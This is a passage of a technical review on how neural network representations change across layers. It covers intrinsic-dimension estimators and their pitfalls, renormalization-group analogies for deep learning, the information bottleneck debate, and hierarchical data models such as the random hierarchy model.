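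The result of 1.00 is convincing partly because the answer was known in advance. With real data, researchers have to look for a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimate stays the same. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate levelled off at 2 with samples of around 1,000 points, then rose with larger samples as neighbours came close enough for the noise to matter. It levelled off because the noise was much smaller than the plane. There may be no such range in data whose variance shrinks gradually from one direction to the next, as in language models with power-law spectra.

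Neighbour estimates also differ greatly from PCA on elongated clouds. Levina and Bickel generated five-dimensional Gaussian data in which every pair of coordinates had the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 the participation ratio is 2.5, but the neighbour estimate stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1. At those highest correlations, the estimate depended on the sample size, because 100 points looked like a line while 2,000 filled out the space around it.

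In high dimensions, no realistic sample gets close to the limit in the definition. Suppose 10,000 points fill a ball evenly. In two dimensions, the distance from the centre to the nearest point is roughly 1% of the radius. In 20 dimensions it is about 63%, and halving it would take a million times as much data. Neighbourhoods this wide reach the edges of the data, which makes the estimates too low. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension, by more as the true dimension rose. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger ambient space made little difference to the estimates.

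### Rise and fall across layers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to image classifiers layer by layer. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) summarises their findings that estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell towards the output, and that networks with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images better. Researchers usually interpreted this to mean that a network first spreads out its inputs to separate their properties, then discards what the task doesn't need. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues reported a similar rise and fall in large transformers, including models of proteins and images.

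Cheng and colleagues (2025) called the peak in language models an "abstraction phase", because the layers at the peak were also the first from which simple classifiers could read out complex linguistic properties. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the peak again in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them new to this kind of study. They then compared sentences that join clauses with "and" to nearly identical ones that nest the clauses with "that". The nested sentences had a higher estimated dimension, and the difference usually appeared just before or during the peak.

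They also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing layers in the peak changed the predictions for these sentences especially often. This links the peak to the models' behaviour, although Baroni and colleagues say a mechanistic explanation is still missing. Other contrasts produced different patterns. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had a higher estimate than their simpler counterparts only up to the peak. After the peak, they had a lower estimate in four models.

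Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured six smaller language models on passages from Wikipedia.

| Model | Width | TwoNN, highest layer | Maximum likelihood, highest layer | Maximum likelihood, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
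| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks lie between about 19 and 22, or 1% to 3% of the width, and hardly change when the width nearly triples. Mabrok takes this to confirm that the intrinsic dimension is far smaller than the ambient one. The similarity between models is harder to interpret, because the measurements used the same source of text and the same sample size, roughly 1,800 representations per layer, and either could have made the peaks similar. The maximum-likelihood peaks are 4 to 8 dimensions higher, so the peak depends more on the estimator than on the model.

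What the points represent matters even more. Mabrok used every token position in a passage, whereas Baroni and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence or text. In the second study, the maximum dimension largely followed input length. It was highest for 100-word texts, lower for 18-word sentences and lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words.

Two studies of models solving problems found no peak in the dimension estimate in the middle layers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded the last token's state at each step while models wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The estimate fell in the middle layers. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, also followed successive states during generation, and the estimate dropped rapidly with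 depth, often to below ten. It rose when they pooled states from more of the 13 types of question in their test set. States from one answer share most of their context, which probably keeps the estimate low. A lower estimate did not reliably go with better reasoning in their models.

So the rise and fall is repeatable for certain samples of text and images, but a different sample from the same kind of model can give the opposite shape.

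### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising half of these curves cannot show the intrinsic dimension at all. Their proof uses the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz maps. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all x and y. In other words, it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L.

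Consider a small ball of radius ρ around x. The function f sends everything in it to somewhere within Lρ of f(x). If μ is the distribution of the data before the layer and ν the distribution after it, then

ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)).

Now take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ). For small ρ this is negative, which reverses the inequality:

log ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

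As ρ shrinks, log ρ goes to minus infinity while log L stays fixed, so log L becomes negligible. The left side then tends to the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side tends to the pointwise dimension before it. The layer therefore cannot increase the dimension.

Matrix multiplication, convolution, ReLU, pooling and the common normalization steps are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. Rounding and hard top-k selection aren't Lipschitz, because their outputs can jump. The argument also covers a union of separate manifolds, since it applies to each one separately. Schulte and Rügamer checked this case by estimating dimensions separately for the images of each class, and the estimates still rose in the early layers.

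The same reasoning raises doubts about one of the original test cases. Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 4.3 for pictures of an artificial face that varied in lighting and two viewing angles. They thought about 4 was reasonable because describing flat pictures of a face takes several basic views. But if pixel values change smoothly with the three controls, the pictures have at most three dimensions in the limit of small distances, however many views it takes to describe them. The excess must then come from measuring at finite distances.

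The result is more drastic for language models, whose representations have dimension exactly zero in every layer. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many finite texts. Each text that can occur has some probability c above zero, so a ball around its representation has probability at least c, however small the ball is. The numerator in the definition therefore stays bounded while log r goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero. Digital images are also finite in number, but Schulte and Rügamer treat this as an artifact of recording a continuous world, whereas there is no comparable continuum between words.

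### What drives the estimates up

If the dimension isn't rising, the similar curves in different models need another explanation. Schulte and Rügamer recorded the last token's representation for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and followed the distances between neighbours from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. Suppose two neighbours are 10 and 11 units away, and a layer adds 10 units to both distances. Their ratio drops from 1.10 to 1.05, and a TwoNN estimate, which is based on such ratios, roughly doubles from 10 to 20. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, so the estimates fell.

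The lengths of the vectors grew in nearly the same way as the distances, and Schulte and Rügamer regard this expansion as the likely source of the distance growth. The ambient dimension can't be the cause, because it stays at 4,096 throughout all three models, and the average angle between representations changed little. For the dimension estimate to change, the representations must also change shape, because multiplying every vector by 3 triples all the distances but leaves their ratios, and therefore the estimate, unchanged.

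Of the measures they compared, spectral entropy matched the neighbour estimates best. It measures how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, and it rose and fell with the estimates in language models, image transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the curves show how variance spreads out and concentrates again. The match is a correlation, and it doesn't hold in every comparison, as the models in *Time in the Residual Stream* showed. The two quantities can also differ widely in elongated Gaussian clouds, where moderate correlation between coordinates reduces spectral measures well before it affects a neighbour estimate.

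### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns distances that shrink to zero, but estimators have to use finite distances. Suppose 10,000 points are scattered evenly over a strip 1 unit long and 0.01 wide. For a point in the middle, the 500th neighbour is about 0.025 away and the 1,000th about 0.05 away. Both distances are larger than the strip's width, so the neighbours lie almost in a line. The ratio of the distances is 2, so Gride estimates the dimension as log 2 / log 2 = 1, although the strip is two-dimensional.

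If a layer stretches the strip's width a hundredfold, the strip becomes a square. This stretch is a Lipschitz map with L = 100. The same point's 500th and 1,000th neighbours are now about 0.126 and 0.178 away. The ratio of these distances is √2, so the estimate is 2. The true dimension is still 2, as the theorem requires, but the estimate has doubled because a difference between inputs that was negligible at this neighbourhood size is now as large as the main one.

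A network that amplifies small but useful differences should produce this kind of rise. Schulte and Rügamer call the estimated curves "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension. This criticism is fair if "dimension" means the limit, and it rules out describing the peak as the true dimension of a manifold. However, they also propose that estimates from a reliable new estimator should never rise from one layer to the next. This would be the wrong test for estimates at finite distances, because it would reject the correct description of the strip.

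The theorem also doesn't rule out a rise in dimension from layer to layer when researchers measure a single token, as they usually do in transformers. It relates a layer's whole input to its whole output, but attention makes the last token's new state depend on the states of all the earlier tokens as well as its own. Many image transformers, for example, collect information about the picture in an extra token that starts out identical for every picture, so its representations initially have dimension zero. After attention has copied in information about the picture, they vary, and their dimension can rise even in the strict sense. The theorem still guarantees that it never exceeds the dimension of the pictures themselves.

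For text, the dimension in the limit of small distances is zero in every layer, so researchers can't use it to compare layers. At finite distances, Ma and colleagues estimate that the vectors for single vocabulary items have a dimension close to the full width of the model. These vectors are a finite set of points, so their dimension in the limit is also zero. Only the dimension at finite distances could be useful for understanding a model.

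### How many words are in the sample

Osman and colleagues studied what a neighbourhood of a given size contains. They assembled texts of up to four sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off at a chosen noun, and recorded the model's state at that noun. Every dataset had N = 10,000 texts, but the number of different nouns, n, took eleven values from 1, where every text ended in the same noun, to 10,000, where each ended in a different one. They applied Gride to every layer of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters, using neighbourhood sizes k from 16 to 512 and comparing the distances to the k/2-th and k-th neighbours.

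Representations of the same word in different contexts tend to cluster. Each noun has m = N/n texts, so a point has m − 1 possible neighbours that share its word. If clustering is strong and k is smaller than m, both neighbours in the ratio belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how context changes that word's representation. Once k reaches m, the farther neighbour must come from another word. Once k/2 reaches m, the nearer one must as well, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. The switch therefore begins at

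n = N/k.

For k = 128, this is about 78 nouns, and the switch is complete at about 156. Of the datasets they tested, the 50-noun dataset is still within single words, the 100-noun dataset is in the middle of the switch, and the 250-noun dataset is past it.

The prediction has no adjustable constants, and it held for all six neighbourhood sizes. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for different k nearly coincided and turned upwards at k/m = 1, though the final layer was somewhat noisier. The switch appeared at the predicted point in all eight models. In the main model, it also appeared there with the maximum-likelihood estimator and with a mixture of nouns, verbs and other words. The clustering assumption held almost exactly in the early and middle layers. In the last layers, the share of same-word neighbours fell to between 20% and 40% for the datasets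 with many nouns, still far above chance.

The effect of vocabulary size reverses at the switch. Below it, datasets with fewer nouns have higher estimates. Osman and colleagues suggest that more examples of each noun reveal more of the ways context can change its representation. The usual downward bias may also contribute, since 128 neighbours make up most of a 200-point cluster but only a small part of a 10,000-point cluster. Above the switch, datasets with more nouns have higher estimates, until extra nouns hardly change which words appear in a neighbourhood. At k = 512 with 2,500 nouns, at least 99.4% of the neighbours already come from other words, and the results are almost the same as with 5,000 nouns.

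Their comparison of nouns with prepositions shows how easily this can mislead. In ordinary text from the same source, again with 10,000 examples and k = 128, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. This doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

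In the first comparison, nouns had about four examples each, so their estimate measured differences between nouns. A typical preposition had over 200 examples, so the estimate for prepositions mostly reflected the effect of context on a single word. In the matched comparison, every word had 400 examples, so both estimates mostly reflected the effect of context. They suggest that context changes a preposition's representation in more independent ways than a noun's, which is plausible for words that depend so much on their surroundings. They do not show that prepositions are higher-dimensional in general. Comparing the two classes by the differences between words would require a larger k or fewer examples per word.

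The mix of vocabulary doesn't explain the peak in the middle layers, which appeared both within and between words. Some datasets near the switch had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to neighbourhoods that start to include other words as the clusters loosen. Vocabulary is also unlikely to explain the contrast between "and" and "that" in Baroni and colleagues' experiment, because the paired sentences share nearly all their words and always end in the same type of word.

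### Reading an estimate with its neighbourhood size

An estimate of 20 at k = 128 means that, among the points in the sample, the 128th neighbour is about 3.5% farther away than the 64th, as it would be in an evenly filled 20-dimensional space. To interpret the estimate, one also needs to know the number of points and how they were chosen, since these determine whether the 128th neighbour is the same word in another sentence, a different word, or the next step of the same answer. The statement "this layer has 20 dimensions" omits k, the number of points and how they were chosen.

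Comparisons between layers are safer than comparisons between datasets, because the points in every layer come from the same texts. But a point's k nearest neighbours can still be different texts, at different distances, in each layer. Plotting the estimate against k is more informative than using a single k. A level stretch suggests that a certain number of directions vary much more than the rest, as in the noisy plane, while a sudden rise can mark the edge of a cluster. The plot doesn't identify the directions or show whether the network's output depends on them.

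## Layers as successive summaries of the data, from 2014

PCA and neighbour distances describe the representation one layer at a time. In 2014, two physicists proposed treating the sequence of layers as a series of summaries, each less detailed than the one before. They took the mathematics from renormalization, a method for working out the large-scale behaviour of a material without tracking every atom.

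A renormalization step replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables (coarse-graining). It then rescales all lengths, so the new description has the same form as the old one but different parameters. Repeating the step shows which parameters grow and which shrink as the description gets coarser.

### A chain of spins

The simplest case is the one-dimensional Ising chain, which models a magnet as a row of spins sᵢ, each +1 or −1. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁), where the coupling K sets how strongly neighbouring spins tend to align. At K = 0 each spin is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and at K = 1 two neighbours have the same value 88% of the time.

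Now remove every second spin by summing over its two possible values. If a removed spin sits between spins a and b, the sum is

e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b)),

which equals 2 cosh 2K when a and b agree and 2 when they disagree. The survivors a and b therefore behave like neighbours with a new coupling K′, where e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. This rearranges to

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. The correlation between two spins r sites apart is (tanh K)^r. The calculation is exact, so the surviving spins keep the correlations they had before. But K approaches zero from any finite starting value, so at large enough scales the spins in every such chain look random and independent.

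### Relevant, irrelevant and marginal

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give an example with several parameters. They describe a family of random images by their brightness φ at each point, and make the probability of an image proportional to e^(−H), with

H = ∫ [y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …] d²r.

The parameter y₀ penalizes brightness far from zero, y₁ penalizes steep changes in brightness, and y₂ penalizes curvature. Replacing each block of b × b pixels with its average changes the parameters to

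yᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) yᵢ.

For b = 2, each step multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by 4. After three steps the factors are 64, 1 and 1/64. Physicists call a parameter relevant if it grows, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. Lin and colleagues group y₁ with the relevant parameters, although it is marginal in this calculation. Either way, only y₀ and y₁ still distinguish one family of images from another after a few steps.

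Whether a coupling grows or shrinks under coarse-graining can also depend on its starting value. On a square grid of spins, the Ising coupling K has a critical value of about 0.4407. K shrinks if it starts below this value and grows if it starts above it. A small distance from the critical value roughly doubles each time coarse-graining halves the grid's width, so that distance is relevant.

### Boltzmann machines as renormalization

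Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, applied these ideas to restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h, and it gives each combination the probability

p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h))/Z, with E = Σ bⱼhⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σ cᵢvᵢ.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts b, w and c until the machine's distribution over v is close to that of the data. One can then use the hidden values as data for a second machine, building a deep network layer by layer.

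The physics side of the mapping is a scheme that Leo Kadanoff and colleagues developed in the 1970s. It links the original spins v to a smaller set of new spins h through a function T(v, h), then sums over the original spins:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v, h) − H(v)).

Here H describes the original system and H′ the coarse one. Mehta and Schwab set T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). H(v) then cancels, leaving Σ_v e^(−E(v, h)), which is proportional to the machine's own distribution over its hidden units. The hidden units are therefore the coarse spins of a renormalization step. The step is exact if it satisfies the trace condition, Σ_h e^(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v, which holds when the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly.

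This algebra is correct, but it barely constrains what a trained machine discards. The substitution works for any energy function, and the trace condition concerns only how well the machine fits the visible data. A hidden unit that copies one noisy pixel can satisfy that condition just as well as one that tracks a large-scale pattern.

Mehta and Schwab therefore also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on simulated 40 × 40 Ising grids with a coupling of 0.408, slightly below critical. The architecture didn't specify which spins were neighbours, yet each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the grid, and the patches were larger in higher layers. The top 25 units were enough to reconstruct the broad pattern of a grid. The result resembles Kadanoff's "block spins", where each 2 × 2 block of spins is replaced by one spin, chosen by majority vote.

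The resemblance is suggestive, but training included a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated in this model, so units with few connections would probably form local patches anyway. A stronger test would have compared the couplings between hidden units with those that renormalization predicts.

Lin and Tegmark objected in an early version of their paper that preserving the free energy does not preserve the distribution. The free energy is a single number, minus the logarithm of the sum of all unnormalized probabilities. For example, unnormalized probabilities of 3 and 1 give the same free energy as 2 and 2 but describe a different distribution. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed, but resolved the algebraic point by replying that their mapping relies on the stronger trace condition,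 which the proposed counterexample violates. They also acknowledged that their original paper had wrongly presented the two conditions as equivalent.

It does not address another objection, which matters more for interpreting networks. Lin and colleagues argue that renormalization makes sense only after someone has specified what to predict. Predicting whether Alice will burn her finger on a liquid requires the liquid's temperature but not the positions of its roughly 10²³ particles, though a different question could require other details. Physicists usually want large-scale properties and choose their coarse-graining accordingly. A Boltzmann machine that only models its data has no such target, so the mapping lacks an observable. Lin and colleagues therefore compare renormalization to supervised learning, in which labels define what matters.

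The analogy is still used in other forms. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) uses the name "representation group flow" for the change in representations from layer to layer, and related work applies renormalization to kernels.

### Information about distant surroundings

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, supplied an explicit target. Their real-space mutual information method divides a system into a small region V, a buffer around it, and an environment E beyond the buffer. It then looks for a small variable H, computed from V, that carries as much information as possible about E. The quantity to maximize is the mutual information

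I(H; E) = Σ p(h, e) log [ p(h, e) / (p(h)p(e)) ].

The mutual information between H and E is zero when they are independent. If H is a fair coin that matches a fair coin in the environment 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. A variable with large variance but no connection to the environment has zero mutual information with it, whereas PCA would rank that variable first. Invertible changes of coordinates also leave mutual information unchanged, but they can change variance.

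The width of the buffer sets one scale, the shortest distance over which information counts. In the Ising chain with K = 1 and no buffer, a spin at the edge of the region carries 0.47 bits of information about the spins beyond that edge. This falls to 0.083 bits with a buffer of three spins and to 0.009 bits with a buffer of seven. Koch-Janusz and Ringel use a buffer about as wide as the region so that H does not simply record details shared with the immediate neighbours.

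The size of H sets a separate scale, which is how much detail the summary keeps. For a 2 × 2 region of the Ising grid, a single hidden unit weighted all four spins equally, as in Kadanoff's blocks. With four hidden units, each unit copied a different spin, so nothing was discarded. A researcher therefore has to choose both how far the information must reach and how many variables may carry it.

The best summary also depends on the system. By the paper's approximate measure, copying one end spin of a long stretch of the Ising chain captures twice as much information as a vote between the two end spins. A majority vote over the whole stretch captures almost no information. Copying single spins is the same as removing the others, so the method agrees with the exact calculation above. For larger blocks on the square grid, the method put most of the weight on boundary spins, through which a block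 affects its surroundings.

A harder test used the dimer model, in which links cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one link. The variables that govern its large-scale behaviour are patterns of links that act like an electric field, and physicists had found them through a non-obvious mathematical mapping. The method recovered these patterns from samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added pairs of spins that were strongly correlated with each other but not with anything else, and the learned summary gave them zero weight.

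An ordinary Boltzmann machine trained to reproduce the dimer data learned patterns orthogonal to the correct ones. Koch-Janusz and Ringel conclude that standard training does not generally perform renormalization. In their supplement, they explain how this is compatible with the earlier algebra. A renormalization step can be exact for any choice of coarse variables, but it is useful only if the remaining interactions are simple and short-range.

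The method also located the critical temperature to within 1% when applied up to four times to 128 × 128 Ising grids. It gave an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15 for the exponent that governs how fast a system moves away from the critical point, compared with an exact value of 1.

This is harder to apply to a language model. Tokens have positions, so one can take a sentence as the region, the next paragraph as the buffer and the rest of the document as the environment. But the coordinates of a residual stream have no spatial order, so there is no obvious buffer between parts of a single vector. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of continuous coordinates.

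### The information bottleneck dispute

Koch-Janusz and Ringel describe their method as a variant of the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999. Given an input X and a target Y, it looks for a summary T that minimizes

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y).

The first term favours discarding information about the input, the second favours keeping what predicts the target, and β sets the balance. Here Y is the observable.

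In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that deep networks learn such summaries without being explicitly trained to. They trained small networks with tanh units on 12-bit inputs and estimated both terms for every layer. I(T; Y) rose first, as the network fitted its labels, and then I(X; T) fell over a much longer period. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that it explains why networks perform well on new data.

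I(X; T) is hard to measure usefully because a trained network normally computes T from X without randomness. If the 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs are equally likely and a layer gives each one a different vector, I(X; T) is exactly 12 bits, however close together the vectors are. For continuous inputs, it is usually infinite. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) calls such measures ill-defined for deterministic networks.

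Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's information estimates changed during training because they sorted activations into 30 bins between −1 and 1. Suppose two inputs give a tanh unit the sums 0.3 and 0.5, so its activations are 0.29 and 0.46, which fall in different bins. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the sums become 3 and 5 and the activations become 0.995 and 0.9999, which share the top bin. The estimated information falls even though the two activations still differ. A ReLU unit would output 3 and 5, which stay far apart.

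Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested this explanation in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). Compression appeared with tanh, which flattens out at both ends, but generally not with ReLU. It also appeared when they used the whole training set at every step, which removes the randomness that supposedly causes it. Compression and good performance on new data each occurred without the other. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, however, networks did lose information about that part. They lost it while fitting the labels rather than in a later phase, and the total information about the input could rise at the same time.

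Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk raised a more theoretical problem in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018). In most classification datasets, each input has one correct label, so Y is a function of X. One can then reach the best possible trade-off at any level of compression with a summary that reports the label with some probability and a blank otherwise, but such summaries reveal nothing about intermediate features. Also, if a network classifies almost perfectly, every layer must retain nearly all the information about the label, so the layers cannot trade prediction for compression. This objection has less force for language models, because most contexts allow several next tokens.

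The finding that networks lose information about irrelevant parts of the input is more useful than the broader claim that deep learning works by compressing its inputs, which has not held up. Measuring this loss requires choosing how finely to bin the activations, and the bin width plays the same role as neighbourhood size in a dimension estimate.

### A hierarchy known in advance

Researchers can more easily test whether layers discard the right details by using artificial data, where those details are known. Lin and colleagues proved that if data arise through a series of random stages, an ideal classifier can undo the stages one at a time without losing any more information about the original cause. Cagnetta and colleagues built a dataset of this type, the random hierarchy model, to test whether training produces such a classifier.

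The model generates an input from its class label by repeated substitution. Its main parameters are

- L, the number of levels of substitution;
- s, the number of symbols that replace each symbol;
- v, the number of different symbols at each level;
- m, the number of alternative replacements for each symbol.

With 8 classes, L = 3, s = 2, v = 8 and m = 4, generating an input starts by replacing the label with one of its 4 pairs of high-level symbols. Each of these two symbols is then replaced with one of its own 4 pairs, and the resulting four symbols are replaced in the same way, which gives an input of 2³ = 8 symbols. Pairs are assigned to symbols at random, but no pair belongs to two symbols at the same level, so every input has exactly one label. The 4 pairs that belong to one symbol are synonyms, because exchanging them never changes the class.

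Generating an input takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, each among 4 alternatives, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 inputs per class and 131,072 in total. In general, with n_c classes and inputs of length d = s^L, the total is n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

A network could solve this task by coarse-graining. If it replaced each pair with the symbol that generated it, the input would shrink from eight symbols to four, then two, then the label. Cagnetta and colleagues checked for this by swapping synonyms and measuring how much a layer's representation changed:

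S = (mean squared change after swapping synonyms) / (mean squared distance between two random inputs).

A value near 1 means the layer treats synonyms as different inputs, and a value near 0 means it ignores the swap. In trained convolutional networks, layers from the second onwards ignored swaps at the lowest level, layers from the third onwards ignored swaps one level up, and so on. The one-layer delay arises because a single linear map generally cannot give all the synonyms of a symbol the same value.

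This invariance appeared at the same training-set size as good performance on new inputs, approximately

P* = n_c m^L.

In the example, this is 8 × 4³ = 512 inputs, or 0.4% of the total. The formula is most accurate for large m, so 512 is an estimate rather than a sharp threshold. Cagnetta and colleagues count the task as learned when the error rate falls below a tenth of the rate from guessing.

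The formula follows from how often each pair occurs in each class. In the example, there are mv = 32 possible pairs at any position in the input, and a class can produce the pair at that position in m^L = 64 ways. Each pair can therefore be produced in 2 ways on average, with random variation of about 1/√2, or 71%, between pairs. Synonyms have the same frequencies, so a learner can group them once it can measure the differences in frequency between pairs. With P training inputs, each combination of class and pair appears about P/(8 × 32) times. At P = 512, each combination appears about twice, so the sampling error is also about 71%. With fewer inputs, the sampling error is larger than the differences.

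In a control experiment that supports this account, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class. Deep networks then performed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, although the hierarchy was still there. Even with the ordinary rules, networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all inputs, as did deep networks whose training settings kept their internal features almost fixed.

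Adding a fourth level to the example would raise the number of possible inputs from 131,072 to 8.6 billion, but the required training set only from 512 to 2,048. The training set can be much smaller than the number of possible inputs even when the data don't lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The same formula applies with m = 8, where every possible string of eight symbols would be a valid input and the data would fill the whole space. The network reduces the problem by treating different strings as equivalent, and estimating the dimension of the inputs would not detect this.

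The values of m and L are unknown for real tasks. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues guess L = 3 and m between 5 and 15, which gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training images, comparable to what modern networks need. Because the guesses range so widely, this is a plausibility check rather than a test of the theory.

### How much context a dataset can support

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, turned the model into a simple language by removing the class labels and training networks to predict the last symbol of each string. Here the useful signal is the correlation between the last symbol and the earlier ones. Symbols that share a recent ancestor in the tree are strongly correlated, and those that share only a distant one are weakly correlated. A correlation is usable only if it exceeds the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√P.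 Reaching an ancestor ℓ levels up therefore takes about

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

training examples. Each further level costs m² times as much data, because there are m more choices on each of the two branches that connect the symbols. For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the thresholds are as follows.

| Levels up to the shared ancestor | Usable context | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
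| 1 | 1 symbol | about 340 |
| 2 | 3 symbols | about 22,000 |
| 3 | 7 symbols | about 1.4 million |

The test loss of small transformers fell in steps near these sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart gave the models a shorter context, the later steps disappeared. In convolutional networks trained on a similar language, representations stopped depending on the choice of synonyms one level at a time, at the predicted sizes. In the classification task, by contrast, the networks had learned all the levels together.

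Real text has no fixed tree, but its correlations also weaken with distance. In a collection of lines from Shakespeare's plays, split into characters, the correlation fell roughly as t^(−1.4) at a distance of t characters. Setting this equal to the sampling error predicts a usable context of

t* ∝ P^(1/2.8).

Doubling the usable context should therefore take about seven times as much data. Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers with different context lengths. For each length, the loss stopped improving beyond a certain training-set size, which grew with context length as predicted. Rescaling the loss curves using the exponent from the correlations made them nearly coincide. The same rescaling worked for Wikipedia articles.

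The amount of data limits the span of the properties a model can learn, which is a concrete example of a cutoff that training leaves in a network. However, the experiments used small models and about a million characters of text, and no one has proved that gradient descent has to follow this route. Pairwise correlations also miss relationships that involve three or more tokens at once. In 2026, *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* extended this work to less regular grammars, and *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* extended it to networks that learn from their own internal representations.

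### Class changes in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, offer another way to separate levels of a hierarchy. They are trained on images with varying amounts of added noise. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to a photograph up to some time t, used a diffusion model to remove it, and compared the result with the original to see which properties had survived.

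With little noise, only details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. At a certain noise level, the class of the object suddenly changed. Above that level, parts of the original sometimes reappeared in a different object. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights.

Sclocchi and colleagues passed 10,000 ImageNet photographs and their regenerated versions through a separate image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. Similarity in the early layers declined smoothly with the noising time t. Similarity in the output scores dropped sharply at around half of the full noising time, and beyond that point the two versions were most similar in the early layers.

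The random hierarchy model reproduces this pattern. Because its rules are known, an exact algorithm can work out the probability of every hidden symbol from a noisy input. Suppose this algorithm gives the correct symbols at one level an average probability p. Sclocchi and colleagues calculated the approximate probability p′ one level up:

p′ = [p^s + f(1 − p^s)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)], where f = m/v^(s−1).

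The number f is the fraction of all combinations of s symbols that the rules allow. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, f is 0.25. Starting from p = 0.40 at the bottom, the probability rises to 0.45, then 0.51, and reaches 0.99 after ten levels. Starting from p = 0.20, it falls to 0.17, then 0.13, and ends at 1/32, the same as guessing. The threshold is p = 0.29. Values on either side of it move apart with every step, as they do around the critical coupling of the Ising grid, so a small change in noise at the bottom can determine whether the class at the top is recoverable.

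This transition exists only if s × f is below 1. When p is close to 1, a small remaining doubt δ becomes about s × f × δ at the next level, because any of the s symbols could be wrong, but the rules allow only a fraction f of the wrong combinations. Here s × f = 0.5, so the doubt halves at each level. If s × f exceeds 1, small errors grow at each level and erase the information about the class. The example with v = 8 and m = 4 lies exactly on the boundary.

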